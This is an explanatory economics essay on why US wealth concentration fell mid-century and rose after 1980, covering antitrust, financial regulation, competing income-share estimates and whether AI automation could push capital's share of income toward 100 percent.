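Monopoly profit can concentrate wealth by raising the value of the owners' shares. Suppose an oil refiner earns $10 million a year with rivals and $16 million without them. Investors who want a 5 percent return will pay $200 million for the company in the first case and $320 million in the second. If the founder owns half the shares, the monopoly makes him $60 million richer. Someone who later buys his shares pays the higher price and earns an ordinary 5 percent. If a court then ends the monopoly, the buyer takes the loss and the founder keeps his gain, so a late antitrust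 suit may not reduce the fortunes of the people who profited most.

A monopoly's effect on inequality depends on who owns its shares and who pays its higher prices. Equitable Growth's *How market power has increased U.S. inequality* describes a study in which the top 20 percent of Americans by income own 89 percent of all stocks and the bottom 60 percent own 7 percent, although the two groups spend about the same amount. If each group pays $40 towards an extra $100 of monopoly profit, the top group receives $89 of that profit and the bottom group receives $7.

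Crane disputes this in *Antitrust and Wealth Inequality*, arguing that rich shareholders and executives don't get the bulk of monopoly profit because firms either share most of it broadly among the people inside them or lose it outside the firm. That was probably truer in 1955, when unions could bargain for part of a large company's profits, than in 1890.

### The Sherman and Clayton Acts in operation

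The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, such as price fixing, and bans monopolising a market. A company may legally have a monopoly, but it may not use unreasonable methods to get or keep one. The more specific Clayton Act of 1914 forbids certain kinds of price discrimination, exclusive dealing and mergers when they would substantially lessen competition, and it limits when one person may sit on the boards of competing companies. Neither law limits how much of a company one person may own.

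The federal government hardly used the Sherman Act at first. The Supreme Court ruled in 1895 that it did not cover manufacturing, and Congress provided no money to enforce it until 1903. In 1904 the Justice Department listed only two professional staff for antitrust work (Schaller 2025, *Competitive Effects of State Antitrust Laws*). The Act may have made some firms larger, because it stopped competitors from agreeing on prices but not from merging. Schaller cites research that attributes part of the merger wave around 1900 to this difference.

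Antitrust enforcement was marginal again from the First World War until the early New Deal, according to ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago. So antitrust can't explain the steepest fall in the top 1 percent's share of wealth, which came between 1929 and 1932.

Courts also applied antitrust law to workers. Phillips (2023) describes how unions were still unsure whether they were immune even after Congress passed new exemptions in the 1930s. When Thurman Arnold revived federal antitrust prosecutions late in that decade, he brought several prominent cases against labour groups. Unions narrowed pay gaps in the 1940s, so the cases that succeeded probably worked against the levelling.

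### Standard Oil

The most famous antitrust case shows how a government can break up a company without reducing its owners' wealth. Around 1899, Rockefeller and his partners put their oil businesses under one holding company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, which exchanged its own stock for the stock of the other companies. In 1909, the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* that this violated the Sherman Act. Its decree barred the parent company from voting its subsidiaries' shares or collecting their dividends, but allowed it to distribute those shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

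The Supreme Court upheld the decree in May 1911, and Standard Oil split into 34 companies. Under a proportional distribution, each shareholder would own the same assets as before, but through shares in several companies. The parent had owned practically all of Standard Oil of Indiana and about 69 percent of a Texas affiliate, Waters-Pierce. A man with a quarter of the parent's shares would therefore get about a quarter of the Indiana company and 17 percent of Waters-Pierce, and would keep his quarter of what remained of the parent.

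Rockefeller's fortune then tripled, from about $300 million when the Court ruled to more than $900 million at the end of 1913, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. Shughart, who wrote the article, is a critic of antitrust, but he reports that the cause is still unknown. The $300 million may have been too low, because Rockefeller had refused to list Standard Oil on the New York Stock Exchange and published no annual reports. The price of gasoline also rose from 9.5 to 17 cents a gallon between October 1911 and January 1913, as Americans bought cars.

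Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues tested and rejected several explanations in *Titan Agonistes* (2004). They found no statistically significant abnormal returns (share price movements beyond what the rest of the market would predict) around the main events of the case. They concluded that investors expected the break-up to be ineffective. Oddly, Shughart's later article lists that idea among the explanations the paper did not support.

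Even if investors expected the break-up to fail, that could explain why the share price didn't fall, but not why the fortune tripled. The rise must have had another source, plausibly a booming market for gasoline, although the surviving financial data don't confirm this. So the case is poor evidence that break-ups enrich owners, but good evidence that a proportional break-up makes them poorer only if the new companies compete hard enough to reduce their combined profits. That was unlikely at first, because the same people owned all of them.

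The break-up may also have made the oil industry more productive, which would have benefited both motorists and shareholders. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, had developed a process that more than doubled the gasoline from a barrel of crude oil. Headquarters thought it foolhardy to use the process on a large scale, and the Indiana company went ahead only once it was independent.

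### Firms grew while fortunes shrank

American production became more concentrated during the same decades that wealth became less concentrated. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics and older business records to measure the largest firms' share of the economy. The 100 largest manufacturers owned about 20 percent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than 50 percent by the 1970s. The top 0.1 percent of all corporations owned 47 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88 percent in recent data.

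Kwon and colleagues stress that these figures don't measure market power. A company can grow by entering new markets, where it adds competition. But if large firms had been the main reason for large fortunes, the top wealth share should have risen in those years, but it fell by about half. A likely reason is that the profits of large firms went to more people. Taxes on corporate profits rose above 50 percent, unions bargained for higher pay, and pension funds bought shares.

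Antitrust could still have kept wealth concentration lower than it would otherwise have been, but the evidence is thin. *Competition Law and Economic Inequality*, an article in an international economic law journal, criticizes the lack of empirical analysis in the debate, and two papers from late 2025 have only partly filled the gap.

Schaller studied the 39 states that passed their own antitrust laws in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, comparing manufacturing before and after each law with manufacturing over the same years in states without one. The number of factories rose by about 10 percent, though probably because existing firms expanded. Profits did not change, and the labour share fell by 4 percent, or 7 percent in industries with trusts. Stricter laws and heavier enforcement made no consistent difference.

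This is a careful test of whether the laws weakened powerful firms, but the abstract of what appears to be an earlier version, *Procompetitive Effects of State Antitrust Laws*, reports nearly the opposite conclusion, so the results seem sensitive to the data or the method. We also can't learn much about personal wealth from the comparison, because the owner of a factory in Iowa may live in New York.

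Amorim Cabaço and Ravn (2025), in *Antitrust, Market Power, and U.S. Macroeconomic Outcomes*, examined more than 6,300 federal cases from the mid-1950s to 2023. Listed companies' shares fell about 1 percent on average when the government sued over their conduct and about 2 percent when it sued over a merger. More antitrust activity also lowered corporate profits and markups, the margin between prices and costs.

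These effects would have reduced wealth concentration, but they are small. If a fortune was two thirds stocks and every company in it lost 2 percent, the fortune would shrink by 1.3 percent. But the share prices would not reflect any effect on firms that behaved better to avoid a suit, and such effects could be more important.

Neither paper estimates the effect on top wealth shares. *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (Babina, Barkai and colleagues, 2024) finds that Justice Department suits between 1971 and 2018 raised employment in the affected local industries by 5.4 percent, but it doesn't estimate the effect on top wealth shares either. There is therefore a plausible mechanism by which antitrust could have helped cause the mid-century levelling, but almost no direct evidence that it did. The case is most believable for the period after 1945, when enforcement was stronger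 and the top share stayed low.

### Utilities and the 1935 law

By the 1920s a few holding companies controlled much of the American electricity industry, often through several layers of ownership. The table shows a hypothetical example with two layers. Each holding company buys half the voting stock of the company below it (strictly, control requires slightly more than half) and raises half the purchase price by selling bonds that pay 5 percent.

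| | Assets, $ million | Bonds, $ million | Voting stock, $ million | Return on stock in a good year, percent | Return on stock in a bad year, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| Lower holding company | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 3 |
| Upper holding company | 6.25 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 25 | 1 |

Half the stock of the upper holding company costs about $1.6 million and gives control of a power company with $100 million of assets. The layers also magnify gains and losses. If the power company's stock earned only 2 percent, the lower holding company could not pay its bondholders. Several real holding companies collapsed this way during the Depression.

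The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new stock market regulator, to remove the extra layers of holding companies and reduce each group to a connected system. The companies fought the law until the Supreme Court upheld the break-ups in 1946. They complied by selling subsidiaries or distributing the subsidiaries' shares to their own stockholders, as Standard Oil had done. The law took control of the industry away from people who had paid for only a small part of it, but it left investors' wealth largely unchanged.

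Price regulation affected monopoly profit more directly than antitrust did. A state commission that caps a power company's return on its assets at 6 percent removes the extra profit without changing who owns the company. Novak, in *American Antimonopoly and the Rise of Regulated Industries Law*, treats such commissions as part of the same tradition as antitrust. Phenomenal World's *After Antitrust* (2025) argues that price regulation and taxes are more direct remedies for inequality than antitrust, and notes that a quarter of the economy had regulated prices in the 1950s and 1960s. Inequality was low in those decades, but it was also low in industries without price regulation, and the article's figures can't show how much price regulation contributed.

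### New rules for banks and stock markets

Congress passed the main laws regulating finance between 1933 and 1935. The Glass-Steagall Act made banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities (buying new shares and bonds from companies to resell them). J.P. Morgan kept taking deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to disclose their finances when they sold new securities, and a second law in 1934 required regular reports and banned the manipulation of share prices. These laws made it harder for insiders to get rich at the expense of other investors.

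The limits on deposit interest, also from 1933, probably had the opposite effect on wealth concentration. In 1979 banks could pay only a little over 5 percent on ordinary savings accounts, while Treasury bills paid about 10 percent but required at least $10,000. A family with $2,000 in the bank earned nearly $100 a year less than it would have at the Treasury bill rate, but a rich family could avoid the limit by buying the bills. The low deposit rates helped savings banks offer cheaper mortgages, so some of the interest that savers lost went to home buyers.

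### Pay in finance

The best evidence that financial regulation reduced inequality concerns pay. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, Philippon and Reshef (2012) compared average pay in banking, insurance and securities with that in other private nonfarm industries. Until 1933, finance paid over 50 percent more. The advantage shrank quickly from the mid-1930s, had disappeared by 1980, and by 2000 was back to about its 1930 level.

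Finance employed better-educated people when its pay was high, but education explains only part of the changes in pay. Workers in finance earned 42 percent more than their schooling would predict in 1933, 3 percent less in 1980 and 51 percent more in 2005.

Philippon and Reshef built an index of regulation from the Glass-Steagall Act, the deposit limits, restrictions on bank branches and a 1956 law that separated banks from insurers. The index accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in pay in finance relative to other industries. But any two series that start high, fall and rise again will match closely, whether or not one causes the other. In a stricter test, they used the change in regulation over five years to predict the change in relative pay over the next five, and the index explained 23 percent of the variation. When they also controlled for new share offerings, corporate defaults,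 foreign investment and the top tax rate, the estimated effect of regulation fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

They still argue that regulation was a cause. Governments tightened the rules after the crisis of 1929–33 and loosened them after the crises of the late 1970s and early 1980s, so a crisis alone does not predict what happens to pay in finance. Finance also began buying computers in the 1960s, but its relative pay rose only after deregulation. These arguments are reasonable, but the record contains only one long fall and one long rise in relative pay, and many other things changed during each.

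Even if regulation held down pay in finance, that would explain little of the fall in the largest fortunes, whose owners lived mainly on capital income. The pay figures also leave out the profits that partners in private banks took. Regulation could have had a larger effect on fortunes by limiting speculation and insider profits. But Congress passed the financial laws within a few years of raising the top income and estate tax rates, so their effects can't be separated in the wealth series.

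## Why did concentration rise again after 1980?

The policies credited with the mid-century fall in wealth concentration weakened from the late 1970s. Congress cut the top tax rates and lifted the old limits on banks, inflation eroded the minimum wage, and unions lost members. The share of wealth held by the richest Americans then rose, as we would expect if those policies had been holding it down. But this sequence is good evidence of the policies' effect only if the rise was real, and if it came when each policy changed and among the people that policy affected.

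### How far wealth concentration rose

The Federal Reserve publishes quarterly estimates of who owns the country's wealth, starting with the third quarter of 1989 (*Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*). By these estimates, the richest 1 percent of households held 22.5 percent of all wealth in 1990 and 31.9 percent at the end of 2025, as CT Mirror reported. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, gives 32.5 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the highest figure in the series. The share held by the poorer half of households fell from 3.5 percent in 1989 to below 1 percent after the housing crash, and has recovered only to 2.3 percent.

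The Fed's series does not cover the 1980s, when many of the policy changes happened. Saez and Zucman's capitalised series does, and it shows the top 1 percent's share of wealth rising from about 23 percent in 1978 to 42 percent in 2012, almost twice the rise in the Fed's figures. Part of the difference arises because the Fed counts pension promises that Saez and Zucman leave out.

Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick think part of the measured rise is an error that comes from assuming everybody earns the same return on the same kind of asset. Suppose rich households own $10 billion of corporate bonds and everyone else has $90 billion in bank deposits. If bonds pay 10 percent and deposits pay 5, the rich receive $1 billion of the $5.5 billion in interest, so the capitalisation method puts their share of the $100 billion at 18 percent. If rates then fall to 4 percent on bonds and 0.5 percent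 on deposits, the rich receive $0.4 billion of the $0.85 billion in interest, and their estimated share rises to 47 percent, although their true share is still 10 percent. Interest rates fell a great deal after the early 1980s, so assuming equal returns can make a constant share appear to rise.

An early version of Smith, Zidar and Zwick's estimates, which assign higher yields to richer people, put the top 0.1 percent's share of wealth at about 15 percent in the mid-2010s, compared with more than 20 percent if everyone is assumed to earn the same returns. The rise since 1980 was also half as large in that version. Saez and Zucman accepted some of the criticism and rejected the rest. Both teams start from about 7 percent in 1978, so the share doubled even in the lower estimates.

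Kopczuk and Saez's estate series is the exception. It shows the top 1 percent's share recovering in the early 1980s and then changing little up to 2000. The later rise is probably missing because the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor widened, so the method missed more of the living rich each year.

### How far income concentration rose

Income concentration is more contested than wealth concentration. Two teams have tried to estimate how all of national income is distributed, including the parts that never appear on a tax return. Gerald Auten, an economist at the Treasury, and David Splinter, who works for Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, concluded in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024) that the top 1 percent's share after taxes and transfers had hardly changed since the early 1960s. The other team, Piketty, Saez and Zucman, replied in August 2026 with a comment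 of the same title.

| Top 1 percent's share, percent | 1979 | 2019 | Rise, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income on tax returns, without capital gains | 7.4 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Pretax national income, Piketty and colleagues | 10.8 | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| Pretax national income, Auten and Splinter | 9.4 | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| Posttax national income, Piketty and colleagues | 8.5 | 15.1 | 6.6 |
| Posttax national income, Auten and Splinter | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

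Both teams agree on the tax return data. Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* points out that they also agree that inequality dipped in the 1970s and then rose, whether income is measured before or after government intervention. They disagree about the income that the returns leave out.

Income on tax returns made up only 58 percent of national income in 2019. The rest includes profits that companies keep, employers' payments for health insurance, the earnings of pension funds and business profits that the tax code exempts. The top 1 percent received 17.2 percent of the income on returns, which equaled 9.9 percent of national income. To reach a total of 19.0 percent, Piketty and colleagues have to assign the top 1 percent about 21 percent of the income missing from returns. Auten and Splinter assign them about 9 percent. Clarke and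 Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income Inequality*, attribute the conflicting estimates to this choice. Tax returns cover a shrinking share of income, but they describe actual people, while any broader measure needs contestable assumptions about who received the rest.

### Auten and Splinter's case

Auten and Splinter argue that the rise in the top 1 percent's share of income on tax returns is partly an illusion, and the Tax Reform Act of 1986 is their best example. It cut the top personal rate from 50 to 28 percent, below the top corporate rate of 34 percent. Many owners then reorganised their businesses as partnerships or as S-corporations, which pay no corporate tax and pass their profits straight to the owners' returns. Profits that had stayed inside companies now appeared as personal income. About a third of the rise in the top 1 percent's share on tax returns between 1962 and 2019 came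 in the few years around the Act. Adding the profits that companies kept raises Auten and Splinter's estimate of the share by 2.3 percentage points for 1960 but by only 0.7 points for 2019.

The decline in marriage also affects the figures. Suppose 1,000 couples file 1,000 returns, so that the top 1 percent is 10 couples. If 500 of the poorer couples separate, the same adults file 1,500 returns, and the top 1 percent grows to 15 couples, although nobody at the top earns more. Between 1960 and 2019, married couples' share of returns fell from 67 to 37 percent overall, but only from 90 to 85 percent in the top 1 percent. Auten and Splinter therefore count individuals. Piketty and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting couples' income equally, so it affects the raw tax figures more than theirs.

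Much of the income missing from tax returns goes to people below the top. Employer-provided insurance and similar benefits grew from 1 to 5 percent of national income between 1960 and 2019, and government transfers grew from 5 to 16 percent. Counting transfers lowers the top 1 percent's share of income by 0.5 points in 1960 and 1.7 points in 2019. Auten and Splinter estimate that the average real income of the poorer half of the population, after taxes and transfers, rose by about two thirds between 1979 and 2019.

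They also point to other researchers with similar results. The Congressional Budget Office found that the top 1 percent's share of income before taxes rose from 9 percent in 1979 to 16 percent in 2019. The 2019 share is closer to their own estimate of 13.8 percent than to Piketty and colleagues' 19.0 percent, though the rise of 7 points is closer to the rise Piketty and colleagues found.

In their update to 2022, whose abstract appears in Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*, they find that the top 1 percent's share rose by another percentage point after 2019, before and after tax. Pandemic relief offset most of the increase until the relief ended.

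### Who earned the untaxed profits?

Piketty and colleagues reply that observable income became much more concentrated, so the top share of total income could have stayed flat only if unobservable income had become much more equal. They list the items that account for most of the disagreement.

| Income missing from tax returns, 2019 | Percent of national income | Top 1 percent's part, Auten and Splinter | Top 1 percent's part, Piketty and colleagues | Effect on the gap in the rise since 1979, points |
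|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untaxed partnership profits | 2.2 | 11 | 65 | 1.1 |
| Untaxed S-corporation profits | 1.7 | 28 | 56 | 0.5 |
| Tax evasion | 4.6 | 11 | 28 | 0.2 |
| Pension funds' income | 6.7 | 6 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Profits that companies keep | 3.1 | 28 | 33 | 0.4 |
| Consumption taxes | 6.6 | 7 | 19 | 0.5 |

Partnerships account for the largest difference. Suppose a partnership spends $40 million on a pipeline that will last 40 years and earns $5 million a year from it after running costs. The pipeline loses about $1 million of value a year, so the real profit is $4 million. But the tax rules of 2019 let the partners deduct the whole cost at once, so their returns for the first year show a loss of $35 million. Government statisticians correct for this when they calculate national income, so they know how much profit is missing in total but not whose it is. Partnerships' tax deductions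 exceeded real wear by $411 billion in 2019, up from a negligible amount in 1980.

Auten and Splinter divide this income in proportion to the depreciation and similar deductions on individual tax returns. Only 5 percent of those deductions come from partnerships, and most come from sole proprietors, who include ride-share drivers and other small traders. The top 1 percent earn about 15 percent of sole proprietors' income but 60 to 70 percent of partnership income. So the method mostly assigns the untaxed profits of pipelines and property companies to the self-employed. The effect on the top 1 percent's share in 2019 is

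2.2 × (0.65 − 0.11) = 1.2 points.

Piketty and colleagues first use the missing profits to cancel the losses that partners reported, then divide the rest in proportion to reported partnership profits. They justify this by noting that many reported losses exist only on paper. For example, Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, bought the Los Angeles Clippers basketball team for $2 billion in 2014 and reported about $700 million of losses over the next few years by writing off the team's intangible assets.

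About 30 percent of partnership income goes first to companies, trusts and other entities, so nobody can trace all partnerships to their owners. Piketty and colleagues tried assigning that income to everyone with financial wealth, including pension savers, and tried treating reported losses as real. The top 1 percent's share of the missing profits stayed between 55 and 72 percent. Their case on this item is hard to dispute, because the profits belong to partners and the only doubt is which ones.

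Of the items that are harder to settle, tax evasion has drawn the most attention. Auten and Splinter use random IRS audits, which find much of the hidden income on returns that report low income or losses. Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020) quotes Splinter's argument that this approach is consistent with special audit studies. Piketty and colleagues answer that such audits hardly examine partnerships and S-corporations. But evasion adds only 0.2 points to the disagreement about the trend, so neither side's conclusion depends on it.

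Auten and Splinter's treatment of sales taxes and tariffs is odder. They add these taxes to the pretax income of whoever pays them, so a person who lives entirely on government benefits has some pretax income because she buys things. They allocate company profits mostly according to who receives dividends, which misses owners such as Jeff Bezos, whose company paid none. Piketty and colleagues accept that people can legitimately disagree about how to allocate profits. They also concede that Auten and Splinter are right to remove taxpayers who live abroad.

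After tax, the two estimates differ mainly in how they allocate government spending on things like defence, roads and schools. Auten and Splinter divide half of it equally, about $4,500 a person in 2019, which adds $18,000 to the income of a family of four. Piketty and colleagues divide all of it in proportion to other income, which leaves the top share unchanged. Auten and Splinter's method follows a long tradition and recognises that everyone benefits from public goods. But people can't save their share of the defence budget, so the method is a poor guide to who can build a fortune.

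Auten and Splinter have defended their approach in general terms, saying that it is data-driven, that they had adopted several of Saez and Zucman's suggestions, and that other assumptions make little difference to the top share (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter*, 2023). Their reply predates the August 2026 comment, so it doesn't address the published argument about partnerships.

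If only the two corrections for untaxed business profits are right, Auten and Splinter's estimate of the rise in the top income share since 1979 grows from 4.4 to 6.0 points pretax and from 1.4 to about 3 points posttax. The true rise is probably between these corrected figures and those of Piketty and colleagues, which are 8.2 points pretax and 6.6 posttax. Both teams find a smaller rise since 1960, because top shares fell between 1960 and 1979. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* puts the posttax share in 1960 at 9 percent in one series and 8 percent in the other.

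### Do the dates fit?

| Policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top income tax rate | 70 percent until 1981 | 28 percent in 1988, 37 percent in 2019 |
| Top estate tax rate | 70 percent in 1980 | 40 percent since 2013 |
| Union members, percent of employees | 20 in 1983 | 10 in 2024 |
| Federal minimum wage | $3.35 from 1981 | still $3.35 in early 1990, after prices had risen by almost half |
| Limits on interest that banks pay | in force in 1980 | gone by 1986 |
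| Separation of banks from securities firms | in force in 1980 | ended in 1999 |

Tax cuts fit the rise in top income shares in the late 1980s better than they fit the rest of the record. On tax returns, including capital gains, the top 1 percent's share of income rose from 11.1 to 13.8 percent between 1985 and 1989, as the top tax rate fell. In Auten and Splinter's broader measure, it rose only from 9.7 to 10.8 percent, so more than half of the increase on tax returns probably came from changes in how income was reported. Top shares did not rise after Congress cut the top rate from 91 to 70 percent in the 1960s, and they kept rising after it raised the rate in 1991 and 1993.

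Year-by-year timing is a weak test of how taxes affect wealth, however, because their effect compounds. In the earlier example, a fortune earning 7 percent roughly keeps pace with national wealth when its return is taxed at 42 percent. If the tax falls to 25 percent, the fortune's share of national wealth is 1.5 times as large after 36 years. The top 1 percent's share in the Fed's series grew by a similar factor, 1.4, between 1990 and 2026. But a fortune earning 5 percent would lose ground at either tax rate. Lower taxes could therefore explain the whole rise in wealth concentration if returns were high, but none of it if returns were low.

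Union membership peaked in the 1950s and the real minimum wage in 1968, but top shares kept falling for years afterwards. Unions and the minimum wage mainly affect low pay, and the evidence for that effect is good. The gap between middle and low wages widened mostly in the 1980s, when the minimum wage was frozen and unions were shrinking quickly. It then stopped widening, while the top 1 percent kept pulling away. Weaker unions may also have left more profit for shareholders, but nobody has measured that effect reliably.

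Financial deregulation coincided with the return of high pay in banking, which by 2000 had regained the pay advantage it held in 1930. Much of this rise came before banks and securities firms could fully merge, so ending their separation can't have caused that part of it.

### What else changed

After 1980, computers also spread, imports became cheaper and more companies could sell worldwide. Computers raised the demand for educated workers just as growth in the number of graduates slowed, and larger markets raised what a successful firm or manager could earn. These developments would have raised top incomes even if the laws had not changed.

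Falling interest rates raised the price of assets, as well as the value of promised Social Security benefits. If investors accept a return of 3 percent instead of 5, an asset that pays a fixed income forever becomes two thirds more valuable. Stocks and private businesses gain most from this, and the rich own most of them.

Auten and Splinter offer another explanation, the ageing of the baby boom. People usually earn most around the age of 50, and the share of adults who are aged 48 to 57 has a correlation of 0.87 with the top 1 percent's share of pretax income. This correlation is weak evidence because each series has only one slow swing, as was also true of the index of financial regulation and bankers' pay.

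Comparisons with other rich countries are more useful, because those countries had the same computers and much the same trade. In Waldenström's figures, wealth concentration in Europe stayed near its low 1970s level, and Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva found that top income shares rose most where top tax rates fell most. So something particular to the United States must explain part of the American rise. Tax policy is a good candidate, but American families also hold less of their wealth in housing and more in stocks than Europeans do, which would raise concentration more in the United States than in Europe when stock prices soar.

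### Saving, asset prices and pay

Thomas Blanchet (2022), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, estimated how much each immediate cause contributed to the rise in the top 1 percent's wealth share since the 1980s. He modelled how saving, returns, earnings, inheritance and movement between wealth groups change the distribution from year to year, and estimated the model from repeated snapshots of the population, without following particular families. Higher saving at the top contributed most, followed by higher returns, mainly from rising asset prices, and then by more unequal earnings.

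This ranking is consistent with a large role for taxes, since owners who pay less tax can save more. But it doesn't prove it, because people also save more when their pretax incomes rise for other reasons. The ranking also makes pay a secondary cause of wealth concentration, so a policy that narrowed only wage gaps would probably have reversed only a small part of the rise.

Asset prices have mattered more in recent years. The top 1 percent's share of net worth was 30.8 percent in the third quarter of 2024, according to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, and it rose by 1.7 points in less than two years, too quickly for a change in saving to explain. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent, about 137,000 households, more than doubled between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, to nearly $28 trillion,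 while the wealth of the rest of the top 1 percent grew 68 percent. More than half of the top 0.1 percent's assets are in stocks and mutual funds.

Piketty told a reporter that the concentration of wealth is "all due to policies", while Saez attributed the current spike mainly to the stock market. These views are compatible, because the market raised the value of the shares and the tax code left the gains untaxed as long as the owners did not sell. Zwick told Osmonbekov that the recent split within the top 1 percent looks like the result of very specific economic shocks rather than a deep structural change. The Fed counts whoever is in the top group each quarter, so some of the households behind the 2026 figure were not in that group in 2019.

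## Would AI concentrate wealth in the same way?

The richest Americans' share of wealth rose after 1980 even though workers still received more than half of the country's income. With AI, some economists expect machines to do most of the work and their owners to collect most of the income. Whether that happens depends largely on how easily machines can replace people. In the past, more machines usually made workers more valuable.

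### Why more capital used to raise wages

A workshop with ten workers and two hammers gains a lot from a third hammer. Once it has thirty hammers, another adds nothing, but another worker adds a good deal, and the owner must pay more to hire one. So when rich people save and buy more equipment, they lower the return on all equipment, including their own, and raise wages.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when relative prices change. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, gives an example. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. The standard formula with a constant elasticity σ is

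Y = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. If k is capital per worker relative to its starting level, capital's share of income is

a × k^r / (a × k^r + 1 − a).

Suppose capital starts with 35 percent of income (a = 0.35) and capital per worker then rises fourfold. Capital's share falls to 12 percent (0.0875 / 0.7375) if the elasticity is 0.5, which makes r −1, and rises to 52 percent (0.70 / 1.35) if the elasticity is 2, which makes r 0.5. The table gives the other results, with each starting level set to 100.

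| Elasticity | Capital's share, percent | Output per worker | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 136 | 184 | 11 | 46 |
| 1 | 35 | 162 | 162 | 41 | 162 |
| 2 | 52 | 182 | 135 | 68 | 270 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have four times as much capital but earn less than half as much from it. In the ten-household country described earlier, household 10 received 60 percent of capital income and 18 percent of wages. If those proportions held, its share of total income would start at 33 percent and either fall to 23 percent or rise to 40 percent, depending on the elasticity.

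Wages rise in all three cases, so a falling labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer. But the calculation assumes that technology stays the same. If AI also takes over tasks from people, the weight on capital rises. With a weight of 0.6 and an elasticity of 2, the same fourfold increase in capital gives its owners 75 percent of income and leaves the wage slightly lower than before.

### Piketty wrong, then right

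In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI could break this mechanism. Piketty had argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow without limit unless shocks or redistribution interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because such growth requires an elasticity above 1.

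There is good evidence that capital does not easily replace labour. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies reached that conclusion, at least for the United States. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares of income. Piketty's contrary evidence came from Britain and France, where capital was scarce in the mid-twentieth century but its share of income still dipped. Trammell and Patel point out that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years.

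However, American history suggests that the mechanism is limited, because it holds down the income that capital earns but doesn't determine who owns the capital. The top 1 percent's share of wealth rose by about ten percentage points between 1990 and 2026, even though most estimates put the elasticity below 1.

Trammell and Patel forecast that once robots and computers can do every job, including making more robots, a shortage of workers will no longer limit what capital can produce, and the share of income going to owners of capital will rise towards 100 percent. They put the Gini coefficient for American incomes at 0.42 and for wealth at 0.75. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which contribute nothing to an automated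 economy, while ownership of company shares has a Gini coefficient well over 0.9. They suggest that the income Gini might reach 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

The fastest-growing firms stay private while they grow, so the gains go only to founders, early employees and large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel expect that share to keep rising, because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology.

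Later events both support and weaken this step. SpaceX, the rocket company that also competes in AI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in November. Anyone can now buy shares in either. But Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and was worth about $1.1 trillion on the stock market twenty months later. Early shares rose less than eighteenfold because the company issued new shares in between, but small savers still missed most of the growth. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the close of the first day of trading had lost an eighth of her money by the next afternoon.

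The last step is inheritance. Young people today can build wealth by saving from their wages, but without wages they would have only what their parents left them, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 5 percent a year, and one spends 1 percent of its wealth each year while the other spends 3 percent. After a century, the first family would be about seven times as rich as the second. Trammell and Patel also expect new entrepreneurs to stop displacing old money once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs. There is no evidence yet to test this, since the large AI fortunes so far belong mostly to founders, not heirs. Trammell and Patel conclude that without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs.

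### What a vanishing labour share requires

Albrecht, an economist, accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it will approach 100 percent. People add to their capital only while its return covers depreciation (the value equipment loses each year through wear and obsolescence) plus the reward savers want for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent. If the return falls below that sum, accumulation stops and labour keeps a share of income.

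The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose capital is worth three years of output, the elasticity is 2, and the other numbers are as before. The yearly return on capital, before depreciation, is then

(0.35 / 3) × (0.35 + 0.65 / √k).

In this example, the return on capital starts at 11.7 percent a year. If capital loses 5 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return after that loss, accumulation stops when the return falls to 8 percent. By then, capital per worker has grown less than fourfold, and capital's share of income is 51 percent. Adding more capital would push the return toward 4.1 percent but no lower, so capital would have to become about twice as productive to keep the return above 8 percent and let accumulation go on forever. AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value each year because better chips keep arriving. If all capital lost value that fast,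 it would have to become about eight times as productive.

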